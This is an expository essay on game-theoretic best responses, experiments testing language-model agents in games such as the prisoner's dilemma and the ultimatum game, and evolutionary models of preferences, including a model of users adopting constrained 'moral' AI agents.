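# Do language model agents play best responses? Evidence from economic games and what it means for models of preference evolution

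## Games, best responses and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists use it to analyse auctions, price wars and wage bargaining, and biologists use it to analyse contests between animals. Its basic standard of good play is the best response, the action that best serves a player's preferences given what that player expects the others to do. Researchers have recently tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the standard games, partly because companies now deploy these models as agents that shop and negotiate for people.

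### Beliefs, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a complete plan of play. If all players move once and at the same time, a strategy is just an action. In a longer game, it is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history of play.

"Payoff" can mean either material payoff or utility. The material payoff is what a player earns, in points, money or contracts. Utility measures how well an outcome serves the player's preferences, and it may differ from earnings. For example, somebody who dislikes taking advantage of others gets less utility from doing so than the money alone would suggest. The tables below list material payoffs, and a "payoff-maximiser" is a player who cares only about their own material payoff.

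Players who move at the same time cannot see each other's choices, so each has to act on a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to what the others will do. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, call this a conjecture and build the definition of a best response on it. Write μ(b) for the probability that a player assigns to the opponent's action b, and u(a, b) for the player's utility when it chooses a and the opponent chooses b. An action is a best response if no other action gives a higher value of

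Σ μ(b) · u(a, b), summed over all the opponent's actions b.

This sum is the player's expected utility. A player can play a best response to a belief even if the belief is wrong. In some games, a player has an action that is a best response to every possible belief, called a dominant strategy. A player with a dominant strategy does not need to predict what the opponent will do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. This requires more than each player best responding to their beliefs about the others, because those beliefs must also be correct. If an opponent departs from equilibrium, a player's best response may therefore be to depart too, and keeping to the equilibrium strategy may be a mistake.

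An equilibrium is pure if every player picks a single action for certain, and mixed if at least one player randomises. Matching pennies shows why a player would randomise. Two players each show a coin. The first player (the matcher) wins a point from the second if the faces match and loses a point to the second if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is stable, since the loser would always rather have shown the other face. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half. Each is then indifferent between heads and tails, so neither gains directly by mixing evenly, but any other mix would give the opponent something to exploit.

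### Regret and exploitability

Regret measures how much payoff an agent loses by not playing its best response. Exploitability measures how much more an opponent who knows the agent's strategy can earn than that opponent would earn in equilibrium.

Take a matcher who shows heads 70% of the time. An opponent who knows this will always show tails, and will win 70% of the rounds and lose 30%, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a round. In equilibrium the opponent would average zero, so the matcher's exploitability is 0.4. (For a player who shows heads with probability p, it is |2p − 1|.)

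The matcher's regret depends on the opponent's strategy. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, every strategy averages zero, so showing heads 70% of the time produces no regret. Against the opponent who always shows tails, the matcher averages −0.4 points a round but could earn 1 by always showing tails, so the regret is 1.4 points a round. If an experiment pairs an agent only with naive opponents, the agent's measured regret can therefore be zero even when a cleverer opponent would exploit its strategy.

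Regret also depends on whether it is measured against the agent's belief or the opponent's actual behaviour. Suppose the matcher expects heads with probability 60% and therefore shows heads, but the opponent always shows tails. The matcher's regret is zero given its belief, but 2 given the opponent's actual play, because it loses a point when it could have won one. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli use the belief-based measure, which isolates the step from belief to action and leaves errors in the belief to a separate test.

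### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore dominant for a payoff-maximiser, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would earn three times as much by cooperating. People often cooperate anyway. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students and online workers play eight versions with different stakes, and between 28% and 64% cooperated across versions and groups. The share tended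 to rise with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, although a payoff-maximiser should defect whatever the size of that gain.

The stag hunt looks similar, but its incentives differ. Hunting stag gives a high payoff only if both players do it, while hunting hare gives some payoff whatever the other player does.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

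Neither action is dominant here. There are two equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and a payoff-maximiser's choice depends on what it believes its partner will do. If q is the probability that the partner hunts stag, stag earns 4q on average and hare earns 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Stag is the better choice only when q exceeds two thirds. A player who has no idea what the partner will do, and so puts q at one half, should hunt hare, even though both players would be better off if they both hunted stag. People play both actions, and which one a group settles on depends on the payoffs and on how its early rounds went.

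The battle of the sexes takes its name from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

| | Football | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Going to the same place is an equilibrium whichever place it is, so a payoff-maximiser should go wherever it expects the other to go, at least if it is fairly sure, but being sure is difficult. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks its own favourite with probability 10/17, or about 59%. The two then miss each other about 52% of the time and average 4.1 points each, which is less than either would get by giving in to the other's choice. People playing once do about as badly. *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated battle-of-the-sexes games* cites earlier experiments with miscoordination as high as 60%. Over many rounds,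 people do much better. *Learning to alternate* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2018) reports that pairs commonly either settle quickly on one of the two outcomes or learn to take turns, and Zhao (2021) also reports that players often alternate from one round to the next. Taking turns gives each player an average of 8.5 points a round.

In the ultimatum game, two players move in sequence to divide a sum, here 100 tokens. A proposer offers x tokens to a responder, who then accepts or rejects the offer.

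| Responder's answer | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | 100 − x | x |
| **Reject** | 0 | 0 |

A payoff-maximising responder accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who foresees this offers a single token. Other Nash equilibria exist. For example, if the responder's strategy is to reject anything below 40, the proposer's best response is to offer 40, and neither gains by changing strategy. But that equilibrium rests on a threat that a payoff-maximising responder would not carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring best responses at every point the game could reach. People offer about 40% on average, according to a survey of 37 studies that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses as a human baseline, and they often turn down low offers.

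### Repeated play and the last round

In a one-shot game, the players play only once. In a finitely repeated game, they play a fixed number of rounds and know the number. In an indefinitely repeated game, they never know whether the current round is the last.

The difference is large for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two payoff-maximisers know that they will play ten rounds. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Both can work this out in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change round ten, they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect throughout. Solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction. Human players do not follow it fully. According to the figures Affonso quotes, their cooperation declines in experiments with a known end and typically stabilises at 10 to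 20% in the final round.

Backward induction reliably leads to a best response only for a player who expects the opponent to reason the same way. A tit-for-tat opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against this opponent, defecting in all ten rounds earns 5 points once and 1 point nine times, for a total of 14. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and the best response, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, earns 32. So for a player maximising their own payoff, cooperating in round three of ten need not be an error, but cooperating in round ten always is, because defecting would earn more.

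The induction starts from a known last round, so it does not apply when players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and both players use a "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Continued cooperation earns each player an expected 3/(1 − δ) points. Defecting now earns 5 points in this round and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more, so mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium between pure payoff-maximisers. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too.

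Backward induction depends on what the players know about when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the models saw only the number of the current round. They did not know which round would be the last, so sustained cooperation in these games is not evidence of a failure of backward induction.

A fixed schedule of turns in the repeated battle of the sexes is an equilibrium even when the players know which round is last. Play in each round is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and a player who breaks the schedule earns zero in that round and gains nothing afterwards. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes turn-taking as not a straightforward equilibrium, which seems too cautious for a fixed schedule.

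### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text and assigns probabilities to possible continuations. To have it play a game, researchers wrap it in ordinary computer code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. The harness writes the model's input (the prompt), collects the answer and keeps the score.

The procedure of Akata and colleagues is typical. Their code turns each cell of the payoff table into a sentence about how many points "you" and "the other player" win for a given pair of choices. It then adds the length of the game, ten rounds, and a question about which option the model chooses. The model replies with a single letter. The code looks up the payoffs, adds both choices and both scores to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model has no other memory of earlier rounds. When two models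 play each other, each receives a mirrored version of the prompt in which it is "you".

The options carry neutral names such as J and F, because words like "cooperate" and "defect" have associations that could sway the answer. Affonso draws the letters at random from six pairs and also shuffles the order of the options. Shuffling is necessary because some models choose by position. Akata and colleagues left several smaller models out of their main experiments because these picked the first option more than 95% of the time, whatever it was. If cooperation were always listed first, such a model would seem to cooperate consistently. Even with neutral letters, a famous game can still be recognized by its payoffs, and a model's training data may include thousands of pages about the prisoner's dilemma. For this reason, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli added their own game with six actions per player,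 arbitrary-looking payoffs and no story.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much its answers vary. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer, and at higher values it gives less likely answers more often. Akata and colleagues set temperature to 0, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli to 0.25, and Affonso to 1. Researchers run each game many times to estimate how often a model makes each choice, but budgets limit the number of runs. Affonso ran five trials for each pairing of 16 mostly cheaper models and only one per condition for nine frontier models, so his figures for individual frontier models are less precise.

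Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Experimenters can compare the same model with this feature on and off, as Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Akata and colleagues asked for one-letter answers, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. The opponent may be another model, a copy of the same one, a person or a programmed strategy such as tit-for-tat. Programmed opponents are especially useful because the experimenter knows exactly what they will do and can calculate the best response to them.

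The harness cannot give the model a reason to care about points, and the model is not paid for them. Unless the prompt includes a goal, as it does in Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's experiments, the experimenter has to infer the model's goal from its choices.

Models of preference evolution are used to study which preferences earn the most and spread. They assume that agents play best responses given whatever preferences they have. Experiments like these can test whether language model agents do.

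## How models of preference evolution rely on optimal play

Most economic theory takes preferences as given. Models of preference evolution are meant to explain where they come from, and in particular why people care about fairness, revenge or the welfare of others when this costs them money. The standard method is the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in a 1992 paper on reciprocal behaviour. Ordinary evolutionary game theory treats individuals as programmed to play a particular strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. In Güth and Yaari's approach, individuals choose strategies based on their preferences. A preference that appears to reduce a person's earnings can then make up for the loss if it changes how other people behave.

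### Two stages and five premises

In the first stage, agents with fixed subjective preferences meet, usually in random pairs, and play a game. They play an equilibrium given those preferences, which may not be an equilibrium in material payoffs. In the second stage, the types of agent with the highest average material payoff grow as a share of the population and the others shrink, regardless of how much utility they got from the game.

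"Spreading" can mean several things here. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, mention that successful individuals may have more descendants who share their preferences, have their decision rules imitated by others, or take part in a larger share of all transactions. Whatever the mechanism, it has to be slow. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, interpret their model as one where preferences change more slowly than actions, so play settles before the mix of types changes much.

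Predictions from these models depend on five premises:

1. The agent has stable preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. The agent best responds to its beliefs.
3. Its beliefs are correct, so play is an equilibrium.
4. Opponents see the agent's preferences, or they do not. (Some models use a probability in between.)
5. Types spread according to their material payoff.

Premises 2 and 3 can fail separately. Premise 3 can hold even when preferences are hidden, because an agent only needs to know how common each type is and how each type plays. When each type best responds to the true mix of types and strategies, the outcome is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

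Premise 1 is already doubtful for people. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which the wording of a game changed behaviour although the payoffs stayed the same. For example, people cooperated at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it was called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". No utility function defined only on payoffs can produce this, and Capraro, Halpern and Perc argue that a different decision rule does not help either. Letting preferences depend on how the actions are described can rescue the premise, but then an agent's preferences in one version of a game may be of little use for predicting its preferences in another.

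### A worked example

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a population of two types. Selfish agents care only about their own points. Conditional cooperators get 3 extra units of utility from mutual cooperation, so they value it at 6. (Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, use these numbers to illustrate their model.) A conditional cooperator's utilities are:

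| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating gives 6q and defecting gives 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1. Cooperating is therefore a best response when q is at least one half, whereas selfish agents always defect.

Let x be the share of conditional cooperators, and suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's type. A conditional cooperator who meets a selfish agent expects defection and defects too, so both earn 1. Two conditional cooperators are in effect playing a stag hunt, with mutual cooperation and mutual defection both equilibria. If they reach mutual cooperation, each earns 3. On average,

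- conditional cooperators earn 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x, and
- selfish agents earn 1.

Conditional cooperators earn more at any positive x, so they take over the population. (If they got stuck in mutual defection, everyone would earn 1 and the shares would not change.)

Now suppose that types are hidden. A conditional cooperator can no longer treat the two types differently. Since only other conditional cooperators might cooperate with it, the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is at most x, and it will cooperate only if x is at least one half. In that case,

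- conditional cooperators earn 3x, and
- selfish agents earn 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x.

When the share of conditional cooperators, x, is 0.8, they earn 2.4 points and selfish agents earn 4.2. Selfish agents earn 1 + x points more whenever conditional cooperators cooperate, so x falls until it reaches one half. Below that, everyone defects and earns 1 point, so selection stops. Conditional cooperators remain in the population but behave just like selfish agents. Universal defection is also an equilibrium when x is above one half, and x would not change in a population that played it.

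### When opponents can see preferences

In the ultimatum game, a preference that seems to lower a player's payoff can raise it. In a 2012 working paper version of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull point out that a proposer may offer more to a responder if it knows that the responder dislikes inequality. A responder who would rather have nothing than an unfair share can credibly threaten to reject anything below 40 tokens, a threat that a payoff-maximiser would not carry out. Such a responder gets 40 tokens instead of 1 and never has to reject an offer. But this works only if the proposer correctly predicts the rejection and then makes the offer that maximises its own payoff.

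Heifetz and colleagues proved a much more general result. They write an agent's utility as its material payoff plus a "disposition". The disposition can be almost anything, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence, and its degree can be positive, negative or zero. In almost every game with continuous actions, and for almost every family of dispositions, some nonzero degree benefits the agent, so payoff-maximisers do not take over the population.

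A disposition affects an agent's material payoff by changing both the agent's own action and how opponents respond. Because payoff is flat at its maximum, a small change in the agent's own action near that point has almost no effect on payoff, but the effect of opponents' responses need not be negligible.

For example, suppose two firms compete, the price is 12 minus their combined output, and production is free. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm's manager values each unit sold at 0.3 in addition to the profit, and the rival knows this. In the new equilibrium, the manager's firm produces 4.2 units and the rival 3.9. If the rival had stayed at 4, producing 4.2 units would have reduced the firm's profit by 0.04. The firm instead earns 16.38, only because the rival's best response is to produce less. Heifetz and colleagues note that, by the same logic,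 a player can usually gain by delegating to someone with different preferences.

Their theorem covers pure equilibria in games with continuous actions, so it does not apply directly to the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt. *Evolution of Preferences* by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) is the main reference for games with a finite number of actions. In its model, any utility function can arise as a mutation, and each player observes the opponent's preferences with probability p. When p is 1, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that it gives the highest total material payoff two identical players can reach by playing the same strategy.

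In the worked example, conditional cooperators can enter a population where everyone defects. They defect against the incumbents and cooperate with each other, which game theorists call a secret handshake. Similar mutants can upset any inefficient outcome. In the stag hunt, for instance, a population that hunts hare is vulnerable to newcomers who hunt stag only with each other.

Allowing all preferences matters because a result that holds for a few types may not hold when more are added. In the worked example, visible conditional cooperators beat selfish agents, but a type that doesn't care about the outcome and cooperates 60% of the time can exploit them. A conditional cooperator facing this type gets an expected utility of 3.6 from cooperating and 3.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. The newcomer then earns an average of 3.8 points, compared with the 3 points that conditional cooperators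 earn with each other. The conditional cooperators lose because they best respond to correct beliefs. Cutting the bonus for mutual cooperation from 3 to 2 prevents this, since cooperating is then a best response only to a partner who is certain to cooperate.

With separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, efficiency is a weaker requirement. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, found that if preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Many divisions of a surplus can meet that condition. With three or more populations, even a Pareto-efficient outcome where every player strictly prefers its own action can be unstable, because mutants in several populations can gain together.

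### When preferences are hidden

If opponents cannot see an agent's preferences, they treat a mutant the same way they treat everyone else, so an unusual preference loses its strategic value. A payoff-maximising mutant that knows how the population plays will choose the action that earns the most against that population. If the incumbents play an action that earns less, the mutant spreads.

Several results build on this argument. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt showed in 1998 that conditional cooperators cannot survive in their model when types are hidden, because they cannot adapt to whom they meet. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied groups of any size drawn from a finite population, and found payoff-maximising preferences to be stable in a wide range of environments, provided the groups are small relative to the population. An earlier version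 of the paper also covered visible preferences, where caring about others' payoffs can destabilise pure self-interest. Ely and Yilankaya (2001) proved that stable populations with hidden preferences must play a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya confirmed this and added a partial converse, that every strict Nash equilibrium, in which any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, is stable.

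These theorems are about behaviour and do not imply that everyone ends up with selfish preferences. In the worked example, conditional cooperators persist when x is below 0.5 because they act exactly as selfish agents do.

The argument uses premises 2 and 3 differently when preferences are hidden. The payoff-maximiser profits from its own best responses, whereas the unusual agent in the visible case profited from its opponents'. The payoff-maximiser's advantage comes entirely from knowing what the population does and calculating the best reply.

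Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a strict Nash equilibrium can become unstable even if players only rarely see each other's preferences. Suppose that each player in the prisoner's dilemma independently sees its opponent's type 10% of the time, and that a few conditional cooperators enter a selfish population. Their preferences add a bonus of 12 to mutual cooperation, so they are willing to cooperate if the chance of getting cooperation in return is at least 1 in 11. When one of them recognises another, it cooperates, because the chance that the other has recognised it too is 10%, just above that threshold. Otherwise it defects. The newcomers average 1.29 points with each other and 1 point with selfish agents. Selfish agents always earn 1, so the newcomers spread.

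This calculation assumes that agents respond correctly even to the difference between a 9% chance and a 10% chance, and that a signal, when it arrives, is completely accurate. Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that if signals are almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often the signals arrive.

Evolution could also change the accuracy of signals. Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that results based on visible preferences are vulnerable to mimics, who display the signs of a cooperative preference and then defect. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, took up this objection by giving each agent a level of cognitive sophistication as well as a utility function. Higher levels subtract more from an agent's fitness. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one sometimes deceives the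 other and can then make it believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Without deception, the two agents see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

In this model too, only efficient outcomes can be stable, apart from some special games. Whether an efficient outcome is stable depends on whether the gain from deviating exceeds the effective cost of deception. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is 2 points (5 instead of 3). The effective cost of deception is the smallest ratio, across the higher levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving an agent of the lowest level. If a higher level costs 0.5 points and works 20% of the time, the ratio is 2.5 and cooperation is stable. If it works half the time, the ratio is 1 and cooperation is not stable. No other outcome is stable in that case either, because mutual defection is inefficient.

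The model drops premise 3 only for the victims of deception. Deceivers know exactly whom they are facing, and victims best respond to their false belief.

### Who meets whom

The results so far assume random matching. Alger and Weibull keep preferences hidden but let similar agents meet more often than by chance, as relatives or neighbours do. Their index of assortativity, σ, measures how much more likely an agent is to meet a given type if it is that type itself, in the limit where the other type is rare. It is 0 under random matching and one half for siblings.

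Write π(x, y) for the material payoff from playing strategy x against strategy y. Alger and Weibull define an agent called *homo moralis* by the utility function

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x).

The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if the other player did the same thing, a version of Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to follow one's own rule of conduct. The weight κ is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent maximises its own payoff, and at κ = 1 it ignores what its opponent will actually do.

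Alger and Weibull's main theorem is that evolution favours the degree of morality that equals the index of assortativity. The logic is short. A rare mutant playing y in a population that plays x meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so it earns

(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y).

This is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ = σ. If residents have this utility function and best respond, they already play the strategy that would earn a mutant the most, so no mutant can do better than copy them. Any type that behaves differently can be invaded. The stability result also requires the residents' best reply to be unique.

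In the prisoner's dilemma above, *homo moralis* always defects if κ is at most one quarter and always cooperates if κ is at least two thirds. In between, the equilibrium probability of cooperation is (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). At the siblings' value of one half, for example, each player cooperates with probability two thirds. The theorem relies on agents finding this mixture exactly, which is a more delicate task than choosing between two actions. (Researchers have since fine-tuned language models on the *homo moralis* utility function.)

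Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given, but Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let agents choose their partners. Matched pairs play a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and neither gains by departing from it. For example, a couple might toss a coin to decide whether they both go to football or the ballet. The matching is stable if no two agents could both do strictly better by leaving their partners and playing some other correlated equilibrium together.

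Evolution does not reliably favour either pure selfishness or pure concern for the joint payoff. Selfish pairs can get stuck in inefficient play. Agents who care only about the joint payoff play efficiently, but they may accept a very small share of it. Two kinds of preferences avoid both problems when types are visible. Agents with the first kind put efficiency first and their own payoff second. Agents with the second kind, which Wang and Wu call parochial, get utility only from interactions with their own type, where they maximise the joint payoff.

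When types are hidden, only parochial preferences keep their advantage. An agent of the first kind may stay in a bad match because a new partner could be a different type and not play as agreed. A parochial agent gets nothing from other types, so it loses nothing by trying a new partner.

Partner choice makes premise 3 more demanding. Agents need correct beliefs about their current partners and about which types would accept a new match, and they must also coordinate on the new agreement.

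### Other rules of choice

A few models replace premise 2 or 3, and their results change considerably. One alternative to Nash equilibrium is self-confirming equilibrium, where players' beliefs must fit what they observe but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. For instance, a proposer in the ultimatum game who always offers 40 might never learn that responders would accept 10. Heller and Mohlin note that under self-confirming equilibrium, preferences other than payoff maximisation can survive even when they are completely hidden.

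Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, changed the choice rule instead. Some of their agents have no probabilities for what the opponent will do and pick the action with the best worst case. They compared types that apply this rule to their payoffs with types that apply it to their regret, in randomly generated games with two players and two actions. If all agents choose this way, only the regret type is stable among the four types they considered. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the same action whether it considers payoffs or regret, so under premise 2 selection could not distinguish the two types. But when agents had no belief about the opponent in just 1% of cases, and a fifty-fifty belief in the rest, only the regret type was stable.

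Agents may also have to learn what to do. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma who try small changes to their strategy and keep those that improve some objective. When both players looked only at their own payoff, about 6% of runs ended in mutual cooperation. When one of them instead aimed for a high combined payoff and equal shares, most pairs ended up cooperating. Selfish learning did well under selection if learning rules changed about as fast as strategies, but other learners regularly displaced it if learning rules changed more slowly. The usual models assume the slower case, since they let play reach equilibrium before selection acts.

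### A moral AI that erodes its own demand

Ao and Wu apply the approach to people who use AI agents to act for them. The evolving preferences in their model belong to the users, who are either selfish or conditional cooperators with hidden types, as in the worked example. An interaction takes place in four steps:

1. The model matches two users at random.
2. Each chooses an AI, at the same time and at no cost. A "moral" AI can only cooperate. An unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect.
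3. Each sees which AI the other has chosen.
4. Both choose among the actions their AI allows, again at the same time.

The solution concept is a type-homogeneous perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In it, users of the same type follow the same strategy, which may involve randomising, and their choices are best responses at each step. Users update their beliefs about an opponent's type by Bayes' rule after seeing the opponent's AI.

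The moral AI is attractive because it solves the problem conditional cooperators have in recognising each other. Its user cannot defect, so a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI can safely cooperate in return. With the payoffs above, the first user to adopt the moral AI gains 5 units of utility when they meet another conditional cooperator (6 instead of 1) and loses 1 when they meet a selfish user (0 instead of 1). Adoption is worthwhile if 5x exceeds 1 − x, which is true when x is above one sixth. Without the moral AI, x must be at least one half for cooperation.

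Selfish users never adopt the moral AI. They keep the unconstrained one and defect against everybody, including those who cannot retaliate.

Take x = 0.4. In the only equilibrium, 70% of conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. The remaining 30% cooperate when they meet it and defect otherwise, because a user with an unconstrained AI now has only a one in six chance of being a conditional cooperator. The average material payoffs are:

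| | Points |
|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator, moral AI** | 1.20 |
| **Conditional cooperator, unconstrained AI** | 1.56 |
| **Selfish user, unconstrained AI** | 2.12 |

All three do better than the 1 point they would earn without the moral AI, but selfish users gain the most, so they spread. Conditional cooperators accept the moral AI's lower payoff because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake, and both of their options give them a utility of 2.4. The share of conditional cooperators shrinks until it reaches one sixth, where adoption has fallen to zero and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40%.

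Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition favours AI systems with fewer moral constraints. Ao and Wu reach a similar outcome for a different reason. In their account, the constraint makes the moral AI useful, but demand for this AI disappears because the people who want it become rarer.

They then relax three assumptions. In the first extension, each user sees the other's AI only with probability ρ. A constraint that the other user doesn't see cannot induce cooperation, so adoption stops earlier. With these payoffs, it stops when the share of conditional cooperators has fallen to x = 1/(6ρ), provided that ρ is above one third. If users see the AI half the time, that share is one third, compared with one sixth if they always see it.

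In the second extension, the constraint occasionally fails, leaving the user free to defect. This makes the moral AI slightly more attractive, because opponents still trust it and its user sometimes escapes exploitation. With a failure rate of 20%, adoption continues until x reaches one seventh, so selection against conditional cooperators goes further. The result holds for failure rates below one third.

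In the third extension, users can refuse to interact after seeing the other's AI, and both then get some payoff below 3. This creates an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not, so both types earn 3 and selection stops. But equilibria that favour selfish users remain. If refusal is worth 0.5 points, some of these exist at shares as low as one twelfth, where nobody would have adopted the moral AI in the original model. Ao and Wu do not predict which equilibrium a society would reach.

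The model isn't based on data, and its time scales are questionable. It assumes that human preferences evolve while the choice of AI systems stays fixed, but developers currently replace their models every few months. Its account of delegation is also optimistic. Ao and Wu suppose that users either tell an unconstrained AI what to do or give it their preferences and beliefs and let it choose the action they would want. In the second case, the AI has to work out the best response itself. It would have to cooperate with a moral AI on behalf of a conditional cooperator, defect against the same AI on behalf of a selfish user, and infer that an opponent with an unconstrained AI is unlikely to cooperate.

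## Telling unusual preferences from mistakes

Suppose an agent cooperates in the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, expecting its partner to cooperate with probability 0.8. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 2.4 points on average and defecting earns 4.2. If the agent is a conditional cooperator who values mutual cooperation at 6, its expected utility is 4.8 from cooperating and 4.2 from defecting, so it has played a best response. If it cares only about its own points, it has given up an average of 1.8 points, perhaps because it overlooked that the game was ending. Premise 2 (agents best respond to their beliefs) holds only in the first case.

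A conditional cooperator and a careless agent can make the same choice and lose the same number of points. Economists call this an identification problem, because the choice fits both explanations. But if both agents learn that their partner is going to defect, the conditional cooperator will defect too, whereas the careless agent may cooperate again by mistake.

Collecting more choices does not by itself separate unusual preferences from mistakes, because an agent that perfectly maximises a utility function makes exactly the same choices as one that perfectly minimises its negative. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that favouring simple explanations is not enough either. Researchers therefore have to control the agent's preferences or assume something about its errors.

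### Stating the objective

The most direct method is to tell the model what to maximise, as Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli do. If the prompt asks for as many points as possible, cooperating in the last round is an error by that standard. But the model may not adopt this goal, and the result doesn't show what it would pursue if the prompt didn't give it a goal.

Early chatbots only partly adopted the goals they were given. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard on a trust game between November 2023 and January 2024. In this game, a sender can pass points to a receiver, the experimenter triples them, and the receiver decides how many to return. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing. Telling the chatbots to play selfishly or unselfishly changed their play more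 than switching the chatbot or the version of the game did. But even chatbots told to play selfishly sent and returned some points.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They used a trust game, a simplified ultimatum game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. GPT-4o cooperated at high rates and responded little to the payoffs, even when the prompt described it as purely self-interested. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, even without such a prompt.

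### Consistency tests

Another approach is to leave the objective open and check whether any objective could explain the choices. Suppose an agent has 12 tokens to spend on points for itself and points for a partner, and the prices vary:

| | Price of own point | Price of partner's point | Own points bought | Partner's points bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Task 2** | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

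In task 1, the agent could have bought the task 2 combination for 9 tokens and had 3 left over. By choosing 2 and 5 instead, it revealed a preference for that combination. In task 2, it revealed the opposite preference by passing up the task 1 combination, which also would have used 9 tokens. No utility function that increases with the number of points can rank each combination above the other.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such cycles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) defines a violation as a cycle of any number of choices in which at least one preference is strict. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Generous and spiteful choices can both satisfy GARP in principle, while erratic choices tend to violate it.

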